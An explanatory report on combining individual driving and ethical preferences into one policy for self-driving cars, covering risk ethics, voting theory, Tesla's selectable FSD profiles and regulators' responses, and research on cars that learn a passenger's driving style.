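# Combining Individual Driving and Ethical Preferences into One Policy for Self-Driving Cars

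## Background: driving policies, settings and ways of combining preferences

A self-driving car has software that steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. Cameras, radar and other sensors detect what is around the car. The driving policy is the rule, or very large set of rules, that uses this data to determine how fast the car goes, where it sits in its lane and when it brakes. Engineers write some policies by hand and produce others through machine learning on recorded or simulated driving. Both kinds must cover choices that human drivers make by habit, such as how close to follow, how small a gap to merge into and how long to wait behind something slow.

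People have different driving habits, so manufacturers and researchers have looked for ways to vary the driving policy to match. A driving profile is a setting that shifts everyday driving between cautious and assertive. A personal ethics setting, so far a proposal, would let the passenger or owner decide how the car weighs their own safety against that of others. A mandatory ethics setting would legally require every car to use the same weighting. Driving profiles, like ethics settings, involve moral choices as well as comfort.

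### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a car on a two-way road catches up with a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The car has just enough room to pass, and every centimetre of extra space it gives the cyclist brings it closer to the lorry.

Suppose (these figures are invented) that a car passing close to the cyclist has a 3 in a million chance of hitting the cyclist and a 1 in a million chance of hitting the lorry. If the car moves over, the chances become 1 and 2 in a million. Suppose also that a collision with the cyclist kills the cyclist half the time and leaves the passenger unhurt, while a collision with the lorry kills the passenger half the time. If the car stays close, the cyclist's risk of death is 1.5 in a million and the passenger's is 0.5. If it moves over, the cyclist's risk falls to 0.5 and the passenger's doubles to 1.0, so the total falls from 2.0 to 1.5. The car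 would therefore move over under a policy that counts both lives equally, but stay close to the cyclist under one that puts the passenger first. Under a third policy, the car would wait until the lorry has gone by, which removes most of both risks but delays the passenger and everyone behind by a few seconds.

This calculation is standard in risk analysis, which multiplies how bad an event would be by how likely it is. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argues that this approach suits self-driving cars better than the examples that dominate press coverage. Those are mostly unavoidable-harm cases, in which every action open to the car will or may injure someone, such as when a child runs out at the mouth of a tunnel and the car can hit either the child or the wall. Few drivers ever face such a case, but every trip involves choices about lane position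 and following distance. Once software fixes these for a whole fleet, a slight imbalance in risk becomes a real difference in the number of crashes. Goodall takes an example from a Google patent, in which a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, and edges away from the truck. This may well be the safest position overall, but over millions of miles it shifts crashes from truck drivers to drivers of small cars, whom nobody has consulted. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that the same patent also provides for leaving extra room for vulnerable road users, a different ethical rule that would often put the car somewhere else.

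To a passenger, such differences look like differences in driving style. In a simulation from *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The version with no ethical constraint steers sideways until it is no longer on course to hit the cyclist, then immediately tries to squeeze past. The version with a limit on the risk it may impose on others stays behind the cyclist for the whole run. A passenger unaware of the limit would probably describe the first car as pushy and the second as patient.

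Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, measured the trade-off between risk to the car and risk to other road users. They ran 683 simulated traffic scenarios with policies that minimised the risk to the car itself (selfish), the risk to the other road users (altruistic), or the average of the two. Compared with the selfish policy, the averaged policy raised the car's own risk by about 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic policy produced the highest total risk because it shifted so much onto the car. In one left turn at a T-junction, the selfish car turned before an approaching vehicle reached the junction, while the cars using the other two policies stopped to let it pass. The percentages warrant some caution because the researchers set by hand how unpredictable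 the car appeared to others. But the T-junction example shows that a choice about how assertively to drive can also be an ethical choice about how to distribute risk.

### Who could decide

The passenger is the most natural of the four obvious candidates for setting the policy. Human drivers already choose how to drive, within the law, and someone who gets carsick has a good reason to ask for gentler braking. But the passenger's choice also affects nearby cyclists.

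At present, the manufacturer mostly chooses the driving policy. Tolksdorf and colleagues describe balancing safety, travel time and ethics as primarily the designer's job. A manufacturer can test one policy far more thoroughly than a thousand personal variants. But manufacturers also sell cars to the people who ride in them, and *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes that this gives developers a reason to shift risk away from passengers, which can leave weaker road users with more of it.

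Lawmakers could make the decision instead of leaving it to private parties, but so far they have mostly regulated how much risk a car may create. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), United Nations and European Union approval rules for highly automated cars use the idea of an "absence of unreasonable risk", while a German ordinance alternates between that idea and the absence of any risk. Such a standard limits the risk but doesn't by itself determine whether the passenger or the cyclist should bear what remains.

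Finally, one could ask everybody and combine their answers. The Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of people which of two groups a self-driving car should spare, made this look practical. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) treats a good voting rule as a way to approximate ethical principles that nobody has yet specified exactly.

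Mixtures are also possible, and probably more likely than any pure form. A law might set limits, a manufacturer might choose a default within them, and the passenger might adjust that default slightly. How much freedom each should have depends largely on how one person's change to a setting affects other people.

### When one person's choice lands on others

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who did not make the choice that caused it. Chimney smoke is the usual example. The owner gets the warmth and the neighbours get part of the smoke, so the owner burns more than they would if all the smoke came back into their own house. An externality can also be a benefit, as when one person's vaccination protects the people around them. In the cyclist example, a passenger who picks the close pass saves time, but most of the added danger falls on the cyclist.

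Externalities become harder to handle when everyone chooses at once and each person's best choice depends on what the others do. In a coordination problem, people do well if their choices fit together and badly if they don't, and there is more than one way for the choices to fit together. The textbook case is which side of the road to drive on. Either side works if everyone uses the same one. Once a convention exists, nobody gains by breaking it, so it largely enforces itself. People first need a way to arrive at one, such as a signal, habit or announcement.

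The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. The same structure arises wherever protecting oneself harms others more than it helps oneself. Suppose two households each choose between a light car and a heavy one. If both choose light cars, each has an injury risk of 2 in 1,000 a year. If only one chooses a heavy car, its risk falls to 1 in 1,000 and the other's rises to 4. If both choose heavy cars, each has a risk of 3. The heavy car is therefore safer for each household whatever the other chooses (1 instead of 2, or 3 instead of 4). So both buy heavy cars and face a risk of 3, when they could have had a risk of 2 by both choosing light ones.

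A convention is enough to solve a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a convention breaks down because each person gains by defecting from it, so something like a tax, a binding agreement or a law has to change the payoffs or remove the option to defect. The remedy for a given car setting therefore depends on which of these problems it creates, if either. Where a common rule looks necessary, somebody still has to decide what it should be.

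### Combining rankings

Social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda worked on it in the 1780s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* dates its modern growth to the twentieth-century work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. The field's basic tool is the voting rule, a procedure that takes everyone's rankings of the options and returns one or more winners.

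Condorcet showed that majority voting between pairs of options can produce a cycle, in which each option loses to another. Suppose a country wants one ethical rule for all its self-driving cars and is considering three. "Passengers first" protects the people inside the car. "Fewest harmed" minimizes the number of people harmed, inside or outside the car. "Vulnerable first" protects pedestrians and cyclists ahead of anyone in a vehicle. The voters fall into three equal groups.

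| | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Passengers first | Fewest harmed | Vulnerable first |
| Group 2 | Fewest harmed | Vulnerable first | Passengers first |
| Group 3 | Vulnerable first | Passengers first | Fewest harmed |

None of these rankings is unreasonable. Group 3, for instance, might think that a car owes special care first to the vulnerable and then to its passengers, and might dislike deciding by the number of people harmed. If the country votes on the rules in pairs, "passengers first" beats "fewest harmed" with the votes of groups 1 and 3, "fewest harmed" beats "vulnerable first" with groups 1 and 2, and "vulnerable first" beats "passengers first" with groups 2 and 3. Each rule therefore loses to another by two to one. This is called a majority cycle, and it lets whoever sets the order of the votes decide the result. If the country first compares "passengers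 first" with "fewest harmed" and then puts the winner against "vulnerable first", "vulnerable first" wins. Starting with a different pair produces a different final winner.

How often cycles occur depends on how voters' rankings are distributed. If every possible ranking were equally common, cycles would become more frequent with more voters and more options. Real opinions cluster, and even modest clustering can make cycles much rarer.

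One might hope that a cleverer procedure would avoid the problem entirely. In 1951 Arrow showed that, under conditions which look mild one at a time, none can. The setting is a finite group of people and more than two options. Each person ranks all the options, possibly with ties, and a procedure turns the full list of rankings into a collective comparison of every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what is now their usual form:

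- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties. If the collective places x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it places x at least as high as z.
- Weak Pareto: if every person strictly prefers x to y, so does the collective.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective comparison of x and y depends only on how each person compares x and y. If nobody changes their mind about that pair, changes of mind about other options leave the comparison alone.
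- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every case, whatever everybody else prefers.

Arrow's theorem is that no procedure satisfies all five conditions. No general method can turn people's rankings of ethical rules into a collective ranking while handling any pattern of opinion, avoiding cycles, respecting unanimity, ranking each pair of rules only by how people rank that pair, and preventing any one person from dictating the result. Collective decisions are still possible, and some methods can still be better than others, but a designer has to choose which condition to give up. Pairwise majority voting gives up social ordering, as the three groups show.

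Most familiar alternatives give up independence. The Borda count, for example, awards points by position, which with four options means from four points for first place down to one for last. A small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts easily to cars, with "brake in a straight line" added to the three rules above and three voters ranking all four. Ann ranks "passengers first" on top, then "fewest harmed", "vulnerable first" and straight-line braking. Ben and Carla both put "fewest harmed" first and "passengers first" second, and otherwise agree with Ann. "Fewest harmed" wins by 11 points to 10. But if Ann moves "fewest harmed" to the bottom of her ballot, it drops to 9 points and "passengers first" wins with 10. This violates independence, because the collective order of the two rules has flipped although no voter changed their own order of them. Ann has also got her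 first choice by misreporting her preferences, an objection to which Borda reportedly replied that he had meant his scheme for honest people.

Dishonest ballots are a problem for many voting rules besides Borda's. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick a winner, whereas Arrow's theorem is about collective rankings. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is that no voting rule satisfies all five of these conditions: (1) the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings; (2) it always returns exactly one winner; (3) at least three options can each win under some set of ballots; (4) no voter is a dictator, meaning someone who always gets their favourite among the options that can win; and (5) the rule is strategy-proof.

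If a public vote on car ethics has three or more possible outcomes, always picks a single winner and has no dictator, then under some pattern of opinion at least one voter can get a result they prefer by lying. The theorem doesn't show that such patterns are common, and a voter who wants to exploit one needs to know roughly how the others will vote. In a poll of millions, a single ballot hardly ever changes the result. Organised groups are a more realistic worry, for instance owners of one kind of vehicle who coordinate their answers.

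There are ways around both theorems, but each has a drawback. Voters could grade the options, say from "excellent" to "terrible", instead of ranking them. Ordering the options by their median grade meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, but this works only if people mean roughly the same thing by a grade such as "acceptable". Using numbers for strength of preference also helps, but Sen showed that it does so only if one person's numbers are comparable with another's. Neither method removes the incentive to lie, since Gibbard proved a broader result that also covers graded ballots. A random dictatorship, which picks one voter by lot and follows that voter's preferences, gives nobody a reason to misreport, but the policy for every car then depends on a random draw.

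### One scale, and more than one

Both theorems require the procedure to handle any combination of rankings. A procedure can do much better if people's preferences share some structure, and one such structure seems quite plausible for driving style. The options lie on a single scale from cautious to fast, and each person has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. Black called such preferences single-peaked, and in 1948 he proved that pairwise majority voting over them never cycles if the number of voters is odd. The option that beats all others is the favourite of the median voter, the one with as many voters' favourites on one side as on the other.

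Say five people must share one speed for a certain road, and their favourites are 42, 45, 48, 52 and 60 kilometres an hour. The median, 48, wins a majority vote against any other speed, because the three people who favour 48 or less vote for it over anything faster, and the three who favour 48 or more vote for it over anything slower.

Nobody gains by lying, either. If the person who wants 60 claims to want 100, the median stays at 48. If they claim to want 40, it falls to 45, which is worse for them. If the group used the average instead, honest answers would give 49.4, and the same person could raise the result to exactly 60 by claiming to want 113. With an even number of voters, the median needs a small change, such as adding one fixed imaginary ballot. Hervé Moulin introduced this idea in 1980, when he described a family of vote-counting schemes that resist manipulation.

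This result is about as good as any in social choice, but it has two limitations. First, the median reflects only the preferences of people who vote. If only car owners vote, the preferences of cyclists and pedestrians don't affect it, and the externality remains. Second, the result requires preferences to lie on a single scale, and ethical preferences may not. A person may have one view on how far a car should put pedestrians ahead of its own passengers and a separate view on how much the number of people in danger should count.

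The guarantee no longer holds with two scales. Suppose each of those two matters is scored from 0 to 10, and people judge a policy by its straight-line distance from their favourite. Ann's favourite is (0, 10), which gives pedestrians no priority and counts numbers fully. Ben's is (10, 0) and Carla's is (0, 0). The median on each scale is 0, which gives Carla's policy, (0, 0). But Ann and Ben both prefer (1, 1), since it lies about 9.1 from each of their favourites instead of 10. Ann and Carla prefer (0, 1) to (1, 1), and Ben and Carla prefer (0, 0) to (0, 1), so the majority preferences form a cycle.

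Richard McKelvey in 1976 and Norman Schofield in 1978 proved that when policies vary along several dimensions, there is usually no policy that beats every other by majority, and a suitable sequence of majority votes can lead from almost any starting policy to almost any other. Fioravanti and colleagues try to avoid this problem by using statistical models of what voters want. They show that if the pairwise majorities under such a model form a consistent order, many well-known voting rules pick the same winner, so the choice among those rules doesn't matter much. Whether people's real views about risk on the road are orderly enough to fit such a model is an empirical question.

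## Tesla's selectable driving profiles

Tesla offers a choice of driving profiles in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its system for steering, braking and changing lanes. Despite its name, FSD is a level 2 system, which means the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Europe* (2026), US drivers can choose among five profiles, from most cautious to most aggressive: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Each profile sets the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes.

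### From the 2018 test to Mad Max

Tesla first used the name "Mad Max", taken from a series of films about lawless car chases, in 2018 for a setting that made Autopilot, a simpler driver-assistance system, change lanes more aggressively. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* reports that Tesla offered the setting to drivers, but Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that it appeared only in beta testing and that Tesla removed it after a public outcry. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the idea at a company event in 2019, saying that drivers would choose whether to accept "a nonzero chance of a fender bender" (a minor collision). He called accepting that risk the only way to get through Los Angeles traffic, though a fender bender usually involves a second driver who has not agreed to the risk.

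In 2021 Tesla gave people testing FSD three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, and told them that a car in Assertive might perform rolling stops, which means passing a stop sign slowly without halting. The software did this at up to 5.6 mph, at junctions where every road had a stop sign and a limit of 30 mph or less, and only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, objected that this raised the risk of a crash, even though owners had chosen the setting and many human drivers do the same on quiet streets. In early 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars and turned the feature off with a software update, although it knew of no crashes or injuries.

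Teslarati reported that by 2024 Tesla had renamed its Average and Assertive profiles Standard and Hurry. Mad Max returned in October 2025 with FSD version 14.1.2. In the release note, reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY". Tesla released the slow Sloth profile alongside it, according to Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny*. Tesla also reposted a user's recommendation of Mad Max: "If you are running late, this is the mode for you."

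Earlier versions of FSD let drivers set their own top speed. Tesla removed that control in version 14 and has no plans to restore it, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, called the control an "anti-pattern", a programmers' term for a common solution that does more harm than good. Tesla would rather train FSD to fit each person's preferences, an approach related to research on cars that learn one passenger's style. Some owners complain that the Standard profile drives too fast, and others that Mad Max sometimes stays below the speed limit. Software updates also change the profiles, sometimes substantially, so drivers can't be sure that the one they chose will keep behaving the same way.

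### The regulator's response

Within days of the release, owners posted videos of Mad Max in use. According to Particle.news' *U.S. Auto Regulator Seeks Details on Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode*, some clips showed FSD driving at 85 mph on highways with a 65 mph limit, and one showed it driving at 65 mph in a 35 mph zone. People post the most striking clips, so the videos can't establish how often the system speeds, but they suggest the profile permits speeding.

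On 24 October 2025 NHTSA said it had asked Tesla for more information about the Mad Max profile. *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the agency also said the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic laws. On this view, a driver who selects a policy written by Tesla commits the offence and pays the fine. Some drivers disagree. *Mad Max Mode on a Tesla??* (KISM, 2026) describes a woman stopped for speeding who told the police officer that her Tesla was in Mad Max mode, and *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* (Richman, 2026) reports a similar excuse from a driver in Colorado.

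The request about Mad Max is separate from a much larger investigation that NHTSA opened on 7 October, before the profile came out. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes an investigation of about 2.9 million vehicles, based initially on 58 reports that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concern cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes.

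In that investigation too, NHTSA holds the driver fully responsible, but it is also asking whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that a driver has no real chance to step in, as when a car stops at a red light and then drives into the junction. This concern applies less to Mad Max, because someone who has selected the fastest profile and watches the speedometer climb to 85 has plenty of time to slow down. A regulator who cares mainly about whether the driver can supervise the car therefore has little reason to object to speeding that the driver wants, even though it is just as dangerous to everyone else.

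NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025) requires Tesla to report details of each incident, such as the software version, any alerts to the driver and the car's speed at the first alert, but not which profile was on. Tesla's answers are therefore unlikely to show whether cars in Mad Max crash more often than cars in Chill.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to supply part of its answers. By September 2026 the number of reports had reached about 80, but the investigation was still at its first stage and had not led to a recall, according to 力基咨询's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). The request about Mad Max appears to have had no public result. Another NHTSA investigation, which concerns how FSD performs in poor visibility and not the profiles, has moved faster. It is at the stage that typically precedes a recall,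 according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

### Other countries and driverless Teslas

In Europe, Tesla has replaced the five profiles with settings called "Max Speed" and "Max Speed Offset", according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. A Tesla representative told CleanTechnica's reviewer that the car's driving style in Europe is somewhere between Chill and Standard. European drivers thus have more direct control over speed and less over style. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, which approved the system, agrees with NHTSA that the driver remains responsible. Speed limits are still contentious, since Tesla requests in *Article 39* that FSD be allowed to exceed the detected limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic.

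Tesla began releasing version 14 in China on 4 December 2026, also as a level 2 system, according to 林's *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* (2026). Chinese drivers can choose from four profiles, and 爱范儿's *64000 元的 FSD V14 入华实况* (2026) identifies the fastest as the equivalent of Mad Max.

Tesla also runs driverless taxis, and it is unclear whether their riders can choose a profile. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that these taxis speed through active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and counts four incidents, none of them a crash. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, Tesla would have to answer for the speed, because the taxis have no supervising driver. The same would apply to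 Waymo, whose riders can't choose a driving profile.

### Who gains time and who bears the risk

A fast profile saves time for the people in the car. Over ten miles of open motorway, a car at 85 mph arrives 2 minutes and 10 seconds before a car at 65 mph. The higher speed also makes a crash more likely and injuries worse if one happens, and people outside the car bear part of that risk.

A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so it is about 71 per cent greater at 85 mph than at 65. Braking distance grows in the same proportion. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second. From 65 mph it stops in about 75 metres, including 15 before the brakes act. From 85 mph it needs about 122 metres. The faster car is still doing 58 mph at the point where the slower one stops. If a human has to notice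 the danger and brake, which might take 1.5 seconds, the faster car is doing 63 mph when it reaches the slower car's stopping point.

In towns, most of the danger falls on people outside the car. If a pedestrian steps out 26 metres ahead on a street with a 35 mph limit, a car at 35 mph stops just short of them, assuming the same reaction time and braking as before. A car at 45 mph hits them at about 30 mph, and a car at 65 mph, the speed in the clip, hits them at nearly 60 mph. Tefft (2013), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, used US collisions from the 1990s to estimate that the average risk of death was 10 per cent at an impact speed of 24 mph, 50 per cent at 41 mph and 90 per cent at 55 mph. An extra 10 mph therefore turns a near miss into a collision that kills roughly one pedestrian in five but usually leaves the people in the car without serious injury.

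Two cars in a collision don't always share the harm equally. Suppose a 2,000-kilogram Tesla runs into the back of a 1,400-kilogram car travelling at 60 mph, and the two cars stay together after the impact. If the Tesla was doing 65, the lighter car's speed rises by about 3 mph and the Tesla's falls by 2. If it was doing 85, the changes are about 15 and 10 mph. Sudden changes of speed injure people inside a car, so the people in the lighter car are harmed more, although they did nothing to cause the crash. If the Tesla hits a barrier instead, its passengers bear almost all the harm.

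The share of the risk that falls on others thus ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the road and the kind of crash. On motorways, where there are few pedestrians, passengers have a selfish reason to be careful, but it may not be enough. In *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, van Benthem (2015) studied western US states that raised their limits by 10 mph. Traffic sped up by only 3 to 4 mph, yet crashes rose by 9 to 15 per cent and fatal crashes by 34 to 60 per cent. Many drivers still benefited from going faster, because the time they saved was worth more to them than their own added costs. But when pollution and injuries to other people were included, the total costs were several times the benefits.

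The externality can also be positive. A driver who picks Sloth gives up some time and makes the road a little safer for other people, though this may annoy whoever is behind. People who weigh only their own interests will choose Sloth too rarely and Mad Max too often.

### The case for letting drivers choose

Differences in how people drive are already dangerous, and the profiles could be seen as carrying those differences over into software. *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden, McLean and colleagues, 1997) compared 151 cars from injury crashes in Adelaide with 604 cars that had passed the same places without crashing. In 60 km/h zones, the risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with each additional 5 km/h above the limit. Still, a person who would drive 85 mph anyway may be safer with a system that never gets tired.

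People also don't necessarily drive the same way with a system's help as without it. Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering in free flow traffic*, tracked 40 drivers around Boston. The drivers were 24 per cent more likely to exceed the limit on motorways when one of these simpler assistance systems was on. Their cars did not have Tesla's profiles, but the result makes it doubtful that a fast profile merely reproduces how its user would drive by hand.

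Another argument is that a car much slower than the traffic around it delays the cars behind and prompts them to overtake. The delay is real, but the evidence that slow cars are dangerous is much weaker than the evidence that fast ones are. Solomon (1964), in *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle*, found that crash rates were lowest near the average speed and rose for both slower and faster cars. Later researchers pointed out that many of the slow cars in such data were slowing down to turn. When Kloeden and colleagues repeated their comparison on rural roads in 2001, they found no extra risk for slower cars, but about twice the usual risk for cars going 10 km/h faster than average.

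The argument is much more convincing for dense, slow traffic. 爱范儿 reports that at junctions in large Chinese cities where cars mix with bicycles and scooters, a car that won't edge forward may never get across. Jalopnik criticizes Mad Max but concedes Musk's point that timid drivers in big cities get cut off repeatedly. A misjudged merge at walking pace usually just dents a bumper, though it could still hurt a cyclist. These points don't support driving at 85 mph on an open road. The US profiles tie speed to assertiveness, so a driver who wants firmer merging also has to accept a faster car.

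Matching the traffic also works badly as a rule once many cars follow it. In an invented example, half the cars on a motorway hold 65 mph and the other half aim for 4 mph above the average. The average settles at 69 mph, and the faster half drive at 73. If four in five cars aim for 4 mph above the average, it settles at 81 mph and they drive at 85. Each of these drivers wants to go only slightly faster than the average, but together they raise it. Offering a choice of profiles doesn't prevent this, but a shared speed limit does if enough cars obey it.

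The strongest practical argument for profiles may be that people will switch off a system that drives too timidly for them. IT之家 reports that an unsuitable speed is a common reason for owners to take over from FSD, and that some do so often. This makes the roads less safe only if FSD drives more safely than they do. Tesla says it does, and 力基咨询 gives the company's figure as one major crash per 5.3 million miles. But two US senators argue in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that Tesla's comparisons are misleading. Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, and compared them with a broader federal category of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. It also compared fairly new Teslas with the much older average car, and counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.

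Even if FSD is safer at a given speed, a fast profile can cancel the benefit. In *The Power Model of the Relationship Between Speed and Road Safety*, Elvik (2009) pooled many earlier studies and found that fatal crashes on rural roads and motorways rise with roughly the fourth power of average speed. If FSD halved the risk of a fatal crash at any given speed, someone who would otherwise have driven at 65 mph would lose that benefit by letting FSD drive at about 77. This calculation makes the rough assumption that the same relationship holds for a single car. A driver who finds Chill too slow might well be content with Standard, which would keep the system on with much less risk to everyone else than a faster profile.

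## Drive My Way: a car that learns one passenger's style

Tesla's profiles give every driver the same few styles to choose from. More ambitiously, the software could learn one person's driving style and imitate it. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this and also responds to remarks such as "I'm late for work". So far it has driven only in a simulator.

### How the system learns a style

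Wang and colleagues first collected data from 30 drivers. Each driver filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through 20 scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The scenarios included merging, overtaking, turning across traffic and braking for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car.

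The system represents a person's long-term habits as a user embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the questionnaire. A second network turns a stretch of the person's recorded driving into another list of numbers. Training adjusts the two networks until a driver's questionnaire and driving give similar lists, while different drivers' lists are far apart. For each stretch of driving, training tries to reduce this quantity:

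loss = −log [ exp(s_own / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ) ]

Here s_j measures how similar the driving is to driver j's questionnaire, s_own is the same measure for the person driving, the sum runs over all the drivers, and τ is a constant that sets how much small differences count. With three drivers and τ = 0.5, if the similarities are 0.9 for the person driving and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others, the fraction is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If all three similarities are equal, the fraction is one third and the loss is 1.10.

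After training, the car needs only the questionnaire, so it can serve someone whose driving it has never recorded. But it has to estimate that person's style from what they wrote about themselves, which means two people who give the same answers get the same style.

Drive My Way adapts a shared driving policy to one person by slightly adjusting its planned speed and steering angle. The shared policy is an existing model called SimLingo, which plans both from the camera image and the route. To learn the adjustments, the software tries four actions in each situation, scores them by how closely they match what the driver did, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

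Short-term instructions use a different score, a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. The car earns the safety points if its time to collision (how long until it would hit something if nobody changed course) stays above a threshold. It loses efficiency points as its speed moves away from a preferred speed, and earns comfort points if it steers and accelerates gently. For each instruction, a large language model proposes the weights, the preferred speed and the thresholds, and human experts review them. An aggressive instruction raises the preferred speed and the weight on efficiency. It also lowers the threshold for time to collision, so the car keeps a smaller margin from everyone else when its passenger is in a hurry.

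### Tests and ratings

Wang and colleagues tested the system on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes, and ended each run at the first collision. The averages were as follows.

| Instruction | Conservative | Neutral | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 71.6% | 71.0% | 67.4% |
| Speed (metres per second) | 6.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Distance to the car ahead (metres) | 30.1 | 27.6 | 26.4 |
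| Travel time (seconds) | 47.4 | 40.8 | 26.9 |

The car drove 25 per cent faster under aggressive instructions than under conservative ones and followed other vehicles 12 per cent more closely. It failed in 32.6 per cent of runs instead of 28.4 per cent, an increase of about 15 per cent. The saving in travel time is probably exaggerated, because a 25 per cent increase in speed should shorten a trip by only a fifth. Some aggressive runs may have been short because they ended in a crash.

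The instructions changed Drive My Way's driving much more than SimLingo's. On the benchmark's efficiency score, the difference between aggressive and conservative instructions was 18.8 per cent for Drive My Way and 3.7 per cent for SimLingo. When a van blocked the lane, the car pulled out into the first gap it could find if the instruction was aggressive, and waited for the other lane to clear if it was conservative.

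An instruction also adds to the style the car has already learned. In emergency-braking scenarios, Wang and colleagues gave an aggressive instruction to cars that each imitated one of four drivers. The overall driving score fell by two points or less for three of the cars, but by 11 points, from 95 to 84, for the one imitating the driver who already drove fastest and closest to the car in front.

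Ten evaluators compared each driver's recordings with the system's imitation and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. For the four drivers in the main comparison, the average ratings were between 7.8 and 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier method. The system had not trained on the driving of two of those four. Five evaluators also watched clips and scored how well the car followed its instructions, how smoothly and efficiently it drove and how safe it seemed. They gave Drive My Way between 7.2 and 9.3. Across all four types of scenario, two evaluators always rated the conservative clips highest, two the aggressive ones and one the neutral ones, so they seem to have rated partly by their own taste.

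These ratings show that the imitation is recognisable, but the study included no question about whether the drivers would want to ride in the car. It also collected no judgements from the point of view of other road users, such as a driver being overtaken. All the other road users were simulated.

In *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a related system that uses language models to sort a passenger's requests into aggressive, normal or conservative lane changes. Given stored examples, the models classified 97 per cent of direct requests correctly but only 82 per cent of indirect ones. The fastest setting changed lanes in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest in 6.2. This system too has run only in simulation, and no human drivers have tried it yet.

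### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Learning from someone's driving makes sense only if they want to be driven the way they drive. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a simulator. The students first drove a test track. In a later session they rode in cars with four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own, which the researchers had disguised. On average they preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Yet on each task at least 80 per cent chose the style they believed was most like theirs, and around half misidentified that style.

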